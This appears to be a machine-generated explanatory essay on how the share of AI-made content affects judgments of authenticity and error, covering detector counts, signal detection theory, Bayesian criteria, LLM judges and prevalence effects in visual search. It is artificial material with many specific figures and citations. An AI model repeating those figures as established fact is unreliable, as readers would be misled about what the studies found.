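# How the spread of machine output changes human judgments of authenticity and error

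## Two questions about machine output, and how answers are measured

Generative AI systems write articles, compose songs, draw pictures and review scientific papers, and people have to judge the results. How well they judge depends partly on how often they encounter what they are looking for. Radiologists miss a larger share of tumours when tumours are rare, and airport screeners miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It could also affect people who try to tell machine-made items from human ones or check machine output for mistakes. In both tasks, the target is the class of item the judge is looking for, and the base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items that belong to that class.

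The first question is whether a machine made something. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after awarding the prize. A journalist had reported that a commercial AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. The matter was still unsettled when *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the case.

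A second question is whether a machine's output is wrong. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) presents a program that labels whole websites as mostly machine-written or not, and checks its labels on sites archived in 2014, before modern language models were in public use. The program had labelled 20 of those sites machine-written, including one that hosts the Bible. Detectors tend to mislabel text that is very familiar to language models as machine-written, and the Bible is usually in those models' training data.

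Whether a machine produced a text and whether the text contains errors are separate questions. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, with notes beside the results that marked the values as placeholders to be replaced with real measurements before submission. The notes show that the results are faulty, but Shah points out that they do not establish whether AI was involved. The origin of the Caine story is disputed, and because it is fiction, nobody is looking for errors of fact.

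The target is a machine-made item for one question and a faulty item of machine output for the other, and the two base rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions a year, of which machines wrote 100, and 20 of those 100 contain a serious error. Some years later machines write 500 of the 1,000, but the systems have improved and again only 20 contain a serious error. The base rate for an editor looking for machine-written submissions has risen from 10% to 50%, while the base rate for a fact-checker looking for serious errors in those submissions has fallen from 20% to 4%.

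Those numbers are invented. There is good evidence that the first base rate has risen, but much less that the second has fallen. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This suggests that output is improving, but the study compared quality and did not report the share of reviews that contained a fault. That share can also rise again if people give better systems harder work.

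### How much content is machine-made

The most thorough count of machine output covers text on the open web. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that scans the public web roughly once a month, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share also varied widely by language and domain. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, and 29.5% for .com pages compared with about 6% for .gov and .edu pages. It was 11.6% for the few hundred most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% for the small businesses and personal sites at the edge of the web.

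In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a figure of 10% of English-language pages, compared with about a third in the study by Visokay's team. Both figures are for much the same web, since Pew's researchers used the same archive a month earlier. Both teams used an open detector from the company Pangram. Pew's researchers reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, added a second detector for English, and adjusted for the detectors' mistakes in both directions. It is unclear how much of the gap each choice explains.

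Both figures include old pages, which lowers them. In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of AI authorship, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found about 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025, using samples from the Internet Archive and one commercial detector. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study of 55,400 articles by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged three commercial detectors and put the primarily AI-generated share of new English-language articles at about 50%, flat since early 2025. The share is much lower in newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper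 articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9% of them.

Graphite's plateau and the accelerating rise that Visokay and colleagues found can both be true. Graphite's figure covers new articles, while theirs covers every page in the archive, and the archive's share can keep rising for years after the share of new material levels off. The acceleration is harder to reconcile with a plateau, but Graphite may have missed some growth. It counted only dated articles, which leaves out other kinds of page, and it did not test its detectors on articles that a machine drafted and a person reworked.

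In music the best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own detector on the tracks it receives. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. The share was 10% at the start of 2025 and 44% in April 2026, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. Yet these tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays in 2025 to be fraudulent. A moderator screening uploads therefore faces a base rate of AI tracks at least fifteen times higher than a listener on the same service does. The count leaves out songs made with some AI help, which Deezer's chief executive called harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Deezer also licenses its detector to other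 firms, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

AI detectors' results conflict most openly on peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on one another's papers. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. EditLens, a Pangram detector that estimates how much AI has edited a text, classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as human reviews polished by a language model, and 44% as human. The team's own detector gave 5%, 61% and 34%. Besides wording, it compares the points in a review with those AI models make about the same paper, because different models tend to make the same points. It caught 91% of AI-generated reviews in its main test, but only 67% when they came from models it had not been trained on. Adjusting for the lower rate would raise its 5% to about 7.5%, still less than a third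 of EditLens's 24%. Most of the disagreement is over which reviews were written by people and polished by a model.

A survey doesn't need a detector, but its results depend on who answers and how candidly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, some of whom were banned from using language models at all. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway. This is the share of reviewers who had any help from a model, so it is not directly comparable with a share of reviews written by a machine.

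### Why a detector's count is uncertain

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and both get into the total. Let *H* be the share of machine-made items that it flags, *F* the share of human-made items that it flags, and *p* the true share of machine-made items. Then

flagged share = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so that *p* = (flagged share − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

If a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share of machine-made pages depends on how many of them it catches. The share is about 10% if the detector catches 90% of them, 15% if it catches 60%, and 31% if it catches 30%.

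*F* is fairly easy to estimate. Almost nothing on the web before late 2022 came from a chatbot, so nearly everything a detector flags in older pages is an error, and Visokay and colleagues used early snapshots to measure this. *H* is harder to estimate because it depends on which models people use and how much they rewrite the output. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the non-English machine-written text in a multilingual benchmark, so they used it only on English pages. He and Govindan found that 20.9% of the websites they sampled from early 2026 were mostly machine-written. They treat that as a lower bound because the inexpensive open detectors they used miss text from the newest models. The detector behind *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) was trained on AI reviews from a single model, and its count probably leaves out many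 reviews that a person wrote and AI polished.

A detector can get the total roughly right and still be unreliable on single items. When Pew's researchers ran 62,370 pages through an open and a commercial Pangram model, the models gave similar totals and agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are human-written and easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

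Here too, the share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on the base rate of machine-written sites. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly machine-written, and a detector that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 sites, it flags 50 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about a sixth of its flags are wrong. If half of all sites were machine-written, about 1% of its flags would be wrong.

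There is less data on images and video. Dolezal and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that web-scale counts of them were urgently needed. The figure people quote is a guess by Hany Farid, a leading expert on deepfakes. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported his estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. His experience gives the guess some weight, but it should not be listed alongside the measured shares. "Fake" is a different category from "machine-made", since it includes old photographs with false captions and excludes honestly labeled AI illustrations. "Widely viewed" also weights items by audience, which in music lowers the share from about half to 1% to 3%.

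### What people believe the share to be

Few judges know any of these figures. The perceived base rate is the share of targets a judge believes there to be, and it can be far from the true one. In a survey that Deezer (2026) commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos in eight countries, 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their playlists. The two figures describe different groups. A single track is also enough to count, so the base rate in a typical playlist may still be tiny. Even so, many listeners who think they have none are probably mistaken.

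People may make the opposite mistake about errors. Dolezal and colleagues asked a sample of American adults whether they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread, and 75% leaned towards yes. The team then checked statements from 33 monthly samples of websites and found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of factual errors (a correlation of −0.19, with *p* = 0.27). With only 33 data points, the team could have missed a modest effect, but they would have been less likely to miss a large one, of the kind most respondents seem to have in mind.

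### Scoring a judge

To describe how a base rate changes someone's judgments, it helps to separate how well the person can tell two classes apart from how readily the person says "target". Suppose two judges each look at 100 items, of which 50 are targets. A hit is a target that the judge reports as a target, and a miss is a target that the judge does not report. A false alarm is a non-target that the judge reports as a target, such as a genuine photograph called AI-made. A correct rejection is a non-target that the judge does not report as a target.

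| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 | 45 |
| Misses | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 20 |
| Correct rejections | 45 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (*c*) | +0.51 | −0.51 |

Both judges get 75 items right. If the targets are machine-written stories, Judge A misses 20 of them and wrongly accuses 5 human authors, while Judge B misses 5 and wrongly accuses 20. This difference would matter a great deal to a prize committee, but the accuracy score doesn't show it.

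The last two rows come from signal detection theory. It assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence for "target", that this amount varies from item to item along a bell curve, and that the curve for targets sits higher than the curve for non-targets. Sensitivity, written *d′* and read "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The judge says "target" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The criterion, *c*, is how far that cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. With *H* now the judge's hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate,

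*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Judge A's hit rate is 30 out of 50, or 0.6, and the false-alarm rate is 5 out of 50, or 0.1. The corresponding *z* values are 0.25 and −1.28, which give a *d′* of 1.53 and a *c* of +0.51. (Papers on AI detectors often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which is a different quantity from *d′*.)

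Under this formula, a positive *c* means the judge is reluctant to say "target", and a negative *c* means the judge is quick to say it. Published papers differ on the sign. Some leave out the minus, and others keep the formula but treat the genuine item as the target, which reverses *c* without changing *d′*. Judge A would then score −0.51 for the same answers. Anyone comparing two studies has to check the sign convention first, because the same *c* can indicate suspicion in one and trust in the other.

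Scores in actual studies can be much closer to zero than these. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort photographs from AI images chosen to be hard to spot. They labelled 51.8% of the AI images and 55.8% of the photographs correctly. The hit rate was therefore 0.518 and the false-alarm rate 0.442, which give a *d′* of about 0.19 and a *c* of about +0.05. Participants had almost no ability to tell the two kinds of image apart and almost no bias toward either answer.

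Accuracy also has the defect of changing with the base rate, even when a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If Judges A and B judge another 100 items, only 10 of them targets, at the same rates as before, Judge A gets 87 right and Judge B gets 63. With 90 targets, Judge A gets 63 right and Judge B gets 87.

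## How much a base rate should move a judgment

Judges A and B never changed how readily they said "target", so each did well at one end of the range and badly at the other. For any judge whose hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F* stay fixed, accuracy is a straight-line function of the base rate *p*:

accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) = (1 − *F*) + *p*(*H* + *F* − 1).

Judge A's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3*p* and Judge B's is 0.6 + 0.3*p*, where *p* is the share of targets in the test. Communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published this linear model in 2001 to explain the results of lie-detection experiments. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine explains that people tend to believe what they hear, so they are right about truths more often than about lies and score higher when a test contains more truths. If lies are the target, most people judge as Judge A does.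 Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). In each experiment, accuracy changed linearly with the share of lies, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for judges who only watched it.

*Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* defends the model against a rival theory, which holds that people do sense whether a speaker is truthful. If they do, *H* and 1 − *F* are both high and the line is nearly flat. The arithmetic holds for any judge whose two rates stay fixed, so the dispute is mostly about how steep the line is.

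### The ideal criterion

A judge can do better than either line by adjusting the criterion as the base rate changes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much to adjust it.

Put zero at the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that the evidence from non-targets centres on −*d′*/2 and the evidence from targets on +*d′*/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An item gives the judge some amount of evidence, *x*. The odds that it is a target are the odds before looking, multiplied by how much likelier a target is than a non-target to produce that evidence:

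odds = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [height of the target curve at *x* / height of the non-target curve at *x*].

For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio of heights is exp[−½(*x* − *d′*/2)²] / exp[−½(*x* + *d′*/2)²]. When the squares are multiplied out, everything cancels except exp(*d′x*). Taking logarithms gives

ln(odds) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *d′x*.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the judge gets the most items right by saying "target" whenever the odds are above 1, which means whenever their logarithm is above 0. That happens when *x* is greater than

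*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d′*.

When half of all items are targets, the logarithm is 0 and the ideal criterion is at the midpoint. The criterion rises when targets are rare and falls when they are common. Because *d′* is in the denominator, a judge with weaker evidence has to move the criterion further for the same base rate.

The table gives the formula's results for a judge with a *d′* of 1.3, somewhat lower than Judge A's or B's, and then for one with a *d′* of 0.5.

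| *d′* | Base rate | Ideal *c* | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | "Target" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 20% | +1.07 | 34% | 4% | 83% | 66% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 0 | 74% | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| 1.3 | 80% | −1.07 | 96% | 66% | 83% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 80% | −2.77 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 80% | 80% |

Suppose a judge must pick out the machine-made stories among 1,000 entries, 80% of them written by machines. A judge who maximises accuracy calls two thirds of the human-written stories machine-made (132 of 200). A judge who kept the criterion at the midpoint would misjudge only 52 of those but miss 206 machine-made stories instead of 34. Shifting the criterion therefore gains 91 correct answers overall.

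When the odds are four to one that a text is machine-made, the judge with a *d′* of 0.5 should call almost everything machine-made, because the evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh those odds. This judge correctly identifies about one in 200 human authors as human, and does no better overall than someone who says "machine-made" every time without reading. The same would be true of the participants in Pavão's study of AI images, whose *d′* was only about 0.19, if 80% of the images were AI-made.

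The ideal judge's accuracy is lowest at a base rate of 50% and rises as the base rate approaches 0% or 100%. In the lie-detection experiments, accuracy rose in only one direction, which suggests that those judges adjusted very little for the base rate, though they may not have known it.

### Accuracy and the people behind genuine items

The judge who accuses 132 human authors is acting rationally. An ambiguous story probably is machine-made when most stories are, and 85% of this judge's accusations are correct. But the other 15% fall on human authors. A human author's chance of being falsely accused rises from 4% to 66% as the share of machine-made entries goes from 20% to 80%, even if the author writes exactly as before. The share of accusations that are correct, which is the figure a prize committee is likely to look at, improves over the same range.

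The formula can take account of this if someone decides how bad each mistake is. Suppose a false alarm is *k* times as costly as a miss. The judge should then say "target" only when the odds are above *k*, and the ideal criterion becomes

*c* = {ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] + ln *k*} / *d′*.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives a more general version that also covers rewards for correct answers. The base rate and the values placed on right and wrong answers are separate terms that add together, so one can cancel the other. With a *d′* of 1.3 and 80% of entries machine-made, a committee that considers a false accusation four times as bad as a miss should put the criterion back at the midpoint, where it accuses 26% of human authors. If it considers a false accusation 20 times as bad, it should set the criterion where it accuses 3% of human authors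 and catches only 28% of the machine-made stories.

When targets are rare and dangerous, as in the tumour and weapon searches where the prevalence effect is best known, the cost term works in the opposite direction. At a base rate of 1%, the same judge maximises accuracy by reporting only about one in 500 targets, which no hospital would want. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the criterion returns to the midpoint and the judge reports 74% of targets.

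Anyone who sets an automatic detector's threshold makes the same choice, often without stating a base rate or how harmful each error is. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on research by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, describes tests of commercial detectors at two kinds of threshold. One maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the other depends on how much of each error a policymaker will tolerate. Under the assumptions used here, the first puts the criterion at the midpoint. This is best only when the effects of the base rate and the relative harm of the two errors cancel out, for instance when half of all texts are machine-made and both errors are equally bad.

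### How much a flag is worth

Most people who use a detector see only its verdict, so they need to know the chance that a flagged item really is a target. This is the flag's predictive value, and it follows from the same rule:

odds after a flag = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*H* / *F*).

When machine-written sites were rarer, a larger share of the flags from He and Govindan's website detector were wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect for any detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-generated by 19. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to 19:99, and only 16% of flags are right. If half are AI-generated, 95% of flags are right.

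This detector's threshold is fixed, unlike the ideal judge's, so a human author's chance of being wrongly flagged stays at 5% no matter how many AI-generated essays other people submit.

A score can mislead in the same way as a flag. In Schnell's example, an instructor's detector displays "98% AI-generated", which most readers take to be the probability that AI wrote the essay. If the maker calibrated the score on a collection in which half the texts were AI-generated, 98% might be the probability for a text from such a collection. Evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 98% multiplies the odds by 49. In a class where 5% of essays are AI-generated, the same evidence gives a probability of 72%.

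The research group Epoch AI measured the error rates of three commercial AI detectors as they were in June 2026. It used 495 passages that 99 writers had published before ChatGPT existed, and AI passages that imitated those writers' styles. Two of the detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the human passages. The third, Originality.ai, flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages (9.7%). It also flagged 95% of the fiction imitations. In a story competition where 10% of entries were such imitations, about half of Originality.ai's flags would be right. If half the entries were imitations, 91% of its flags would be right. Both estimates are rough because they depend on 16 mistakes.

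Zero false alarms in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. The upper limit could be higher, because each writer supplied five passages, so they aren't fully independent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and Pangram's 90% hit rate on imitations, only 60% of flags would be right if 1% of texts were machine-made.

The false-alarm rate also depends on who is writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic documents written by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022. One method wrongly flagged 0.2% of the documents and another 25.2%. Several methods that rely on simple measures of word predictability flagged nearly all of them. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem, because an assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. Any detector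 that works from a single text and catches a useful share of AI writing must therefore wrongly flag some students' work, at a rate that depends on how much student writing overlaps with AI output. Garland concludes that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

### How people depart from the ideal

When the base rate changes, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism or "sluggish beta". *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) cites examples from factory inspection, reading dental images and detecting military targets.

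Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured the shortfall online with 319 people. Each trial showed two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and participants chose the one with more dots. On some trials, a message said that one side was three times as likely as the other to be correct. On these trials, the median ideal criterion was between 0.76 and 0.95 away from neutral, depending on the side and on whether the message came before or after the dots. The median participant's criterion was between 0.55 and 0.75 away, roughly three quarters as far. On other trials, the message offered three points for a correct answer on one side and one point on the other. The ideal criterion moved about as much on these trials, but participants moved theirs only about a third as far as they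 should have.

The first of those results compares participants with the odds they were told. The message said the favoured side was "3 times more likely", which means 75% of trials, but that side was correct on only 66%. Measured against the true odds, participants moved slightly too far. They got no feedback and behaved the same in both halves of the experiment, so they probably had not discovered the discrepancy, and comparing them with the stated odds seems fairer. The second result is unaffected because the rewards were exactly as stated.

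If people who judge authorship behave in the same way, they would respond more fully to a high share of machine-made items than to a warning that false accusations are harmful. For the committee that considers a false accusation four times as bad as a miss, the adjustments for the base rate and for the harm of false accusations should cancel. If it made three quarters of the first adjustment and a third of the second, it would accuse 42% of human authors instead of 26%. This is a guess based on an experiment with dots, in which no trial combined the two kinds of message.

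Shifting too little for the base rate alone reduces accuracy only slightly. In the example with a *d′* of 1.3 and a base rate of 80%, a judge who makes three quarters of the full shift gets 829 of 1,000 items right instead of 833, and accuses 20 fewer human authors. It is not surprising that people shift too little when the full shift would gain them so little.

People fall further short of the ideal shift in criterion when the evidence is weak, which is when the ideal shift is largest. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants judged images at seven levels of contrast, and the gap between their criterion and the ideal one grew as the contrast fell. The gap was similar in autistic and non-autistic participants. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* left out the study phase of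 a memory test, so participants had nothing to remember, but most still relied partly on information they knew to be useless. A person who can hardly tell AI images from photographs is therefore unlikely to call everything AI-made, even when doing so would be most accurate.

These judges were looking at something and deciding what it was. People who instead read a base rate in words and have to combine it with other information often ignore it. In a well-known problem from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that the taxi was blue at 80%, according to *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?*. The witness is in effect a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 20%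 false-alarm rate, so the testimony multiplies the odds that the taxi was blue by 4, from 15:85 to 60:85, which is a probability of 41%.

Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from neglecting base rates. For *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) recruited 28 radiologists at a conference and described a program that checks mammograms for cancer. On each trial, the radiologists were shown the base rate of cancer, the program's hit and false-alarm rates, and its verdict on one mammogram. They then estimated the chance of cancer without seeing the mammogram. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive verdict means a 9% chance of cancer at a base rate of 0.5%, and a 50% chance at a base rate of 5%. Yet the base rate had no significant effect on the radiologists' estimates, which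 were 30 percentage points too high on average.

Besides neglecting the base rate, they overestimated the chance of cancer even when the program had a 100% hit rate and found nothing, which made the true chance zero. The task was unlike clinical work, where radiologists see the image and decide whether to recall the patient. It was closer to the situation of an instructor who receives a detector's verdict on an essay.

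Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) also note in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* that people often neglect base rates in reasoning problems but not in perceptual ones. In their experiment, participants sorted tilted ellipses into two categories while the share of each category changed without warning every 80 to 120 trials. Participants followed the changes, but their behaviour fitted a running average of recent items that leaned towards equal shares. On that account, someone who looks through a stream of images will partly adapt to the share of each kind, while someone who reads that share in a report may not use it at all.

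### Language models as judges

Language models can also do the judging, and the probabilities a model gives each answer show directly how far a stated base rate moves its judgment. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, in November 2026. Each had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which its developer trained further to act as an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study.

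In the log-odds formula above, the base rate adds the same amount whatever the evidence. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should therefore raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16, or 2.77 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies the odds by 16.

The base models moved too little, between 0.18 and 1.40 nats. Five of the six post-trained models moved too much, between 3.67 and 10.93 nats. The largest shift multiplied the odds by about 56,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, moved 1.21 nats, about the same as its base version.

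The exact sizes of these shifts are not very stable. When Laubrock named the human share first instead of the AI share, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats, which is still twice the ideal. Post-trained models also give more extreme probabilities in general, so their raw shifts are larger. Relative to how much the models' answers varied from text to text, the base rate still gained weight in most models after post-training, but by less than in the raw figures.

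In a third of the comparisons, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% did not move the criterion, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares. Many models also had a *d′* close to zero, and some ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. An ideal judge with so little ability to tell the texts apart would give every text the answer that the base rate favours, so it would change every answer when the stated share rose.

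## Why rare targets are missed in medical scans and luggage

Most of what psychologists know about how people respond to rare targets comes from visual search, in which someone looks for one kind of object among many others. In a typical laboratory search, half the displays contain a target, but cancer is much rarer in screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives a prevalence of three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, had already tested the effect of low prevalence with Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants searched displays that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

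At those rates, someone who looks at 1,000 displays misses 35 of 500 targets when they are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. The searcher may seem to be doing well because the total number of misses falls, but each tumour or weapon is about four times as likely to be missed.

Psychologists already knew that people miss rare signals in vigilance tasks, where a signal can come and go while the observer's attention wanders. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, point out that people also miss rare targets in visual search, where they can look at each display for as long as they like. Lapses of attention therefore can't be the whole explanation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no target" start to end their searches sooner, and so miss some of the few targets that do appear.

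### Two thresholds

Giving up sooner is half of the explanation that most researchers now use. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argue in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that prevalence changes two thresholds.

Suppose an airport screener is looking at an X-ray of a full suitcase and deciding whether each object is a weapon. The item criterion is how much an object has to look like a weapon before the screener calls it one. The quitting threshold is how long the screener searches without finding a weapon before clearing the bag. When weapons are rare, the item criterion rises, so the screener may look straight at a knife and take it for a pen. The quitting threshold also falls, so the screener may clear the bag without having looked at the knife.

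Wolfe and Van Wert made prevalence rise and fall smoothly over 1,000 trials. Participants' criterion tracked prevalence, as did the time they took to answer "absent". Their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not vary with prevalence. A single criterion for the whole display could explain why people trade misses for false alarms as prevalence changes, but not why they also change how long they search before answering "absent".

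Radiologists' eye movements show both kinds of miss. Wolfe describes how researchers who track these movements sort missed tumours into three types. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the tumour. In a recognition error, the radiologist's eyes rest on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for longer but still doesn't report it. Studies of bone, breast and lung images have traditionally found the three types in roughly equal numbers. A low quitting threshold should produce more search errors, and a high item criterion should produce more decision errors.

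The quitting threshold also depends on how quickly people have been finding targets. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tested this by using an eye tracker to add a target to a display after the search had begun, without the participant noticing the change. Participants whose targets turned up early, at around two seconds, gave up on target-free displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items than participants whose targets turned up at around four seconds. If proofreading works the same way, a reviewer who mostly catches obvious errors will learn to stop reading too soon to catch subtle ones.

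### When most displays contain a target

Experiments with common targets are the closest laboratory match to a stream in which most items are machine-made. In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert had people search simulated luggage in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Participants' criterion shifted in the opposite direction from the low-prevalence shift. They became more willing to report a target, and false alarms increased. They also became much slower to say that a bag contained no target.

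In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) asked 40 undergraduates, one of whom did not finish, to look for a letter T among rotated Ls in displays of 24 letters. Each participant searched at low, medium and high prevalence, with a target present in 10%, 50% and 90% of displays respectively, and received feedback after every answer. The table covers searches that participants ended themselves, and its letter counts come only from displays with no limit on looking. The criterion in the last column is calculated from the group's average hit and false-alarm rates.

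| Prevalence | Hits | False alarms | Letters inspected | Time to a correct "absent" | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 1% | 7.3 | 5.4 s | +1.17 |
| 50% | 67% | 10% | 9.6 | 7.0 s | +0.41 |
| 90% | 82% | 28% | 12.9 | 8.7 s | −0.17 |

Both thresholds seem to have moved. Participants inspected almost twice as many letters at 90% prevalence as at 10%, and were far more willing to report a target. Even so, they were only slightly biased towards "present" at 90%. The formula gives an ideal criterion of about −1.5 for people with their sensitivity, which is a much stronger bias.

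The 28% false-alarm rate at 90% prevalence is the least certain number in the table. At that prevalence, each block had 27 displays with a target and only three without one, so the rate is based on very few answers per person. Its standard error is 7 percentage points, which means the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. The increase from 1% is still much too large to be chance.

These false alarms also raise a problem for the two-threshold account. In the version Peltier and Becker tested, people always answer "absent" if they give up before finding a target. Every false alarm must then come from mistaking another object for the target, but a T is not very hard to tell from an L. Peltier and Becker suspected that participants were guessing, so on some trials they removed the display after five or ten fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) and asked for an answer.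 At 90% prevalence, participants reported a target on 68% of the displays without one after five fixations, and on 61% after ten. At 10% prevalence, the figures were 6% and 3%.

This guessing was fairly sensible. After five fixations at 90% prevalence, participants had inspected about three of the 24 letters. Each letter had a 3.75% chance of being the target T, so Peltier and Becker calculated a 78% chance that it was among the other 21. Participants guessed "present" a little less often than that in every condition. Peltier and Becker acknowledge that cutting a search short may have forced people to guess in a way they otherwise wouldn't.

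An experiment with no such interruption supports the same conclusion. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (Schwark, Macdonald and colleagues, 2013), participants could report a target either by clicking on it or by pressing a button that meant only "there is one". As Peltier and Becker describe the study, participants searched for an X among other letters and earned bonus points for clicking on it, so anyone who had seen the X had a reason to click. Yet participants often pressed the button instead, and they did so more when 96% of displays contained an X than when 50% did.

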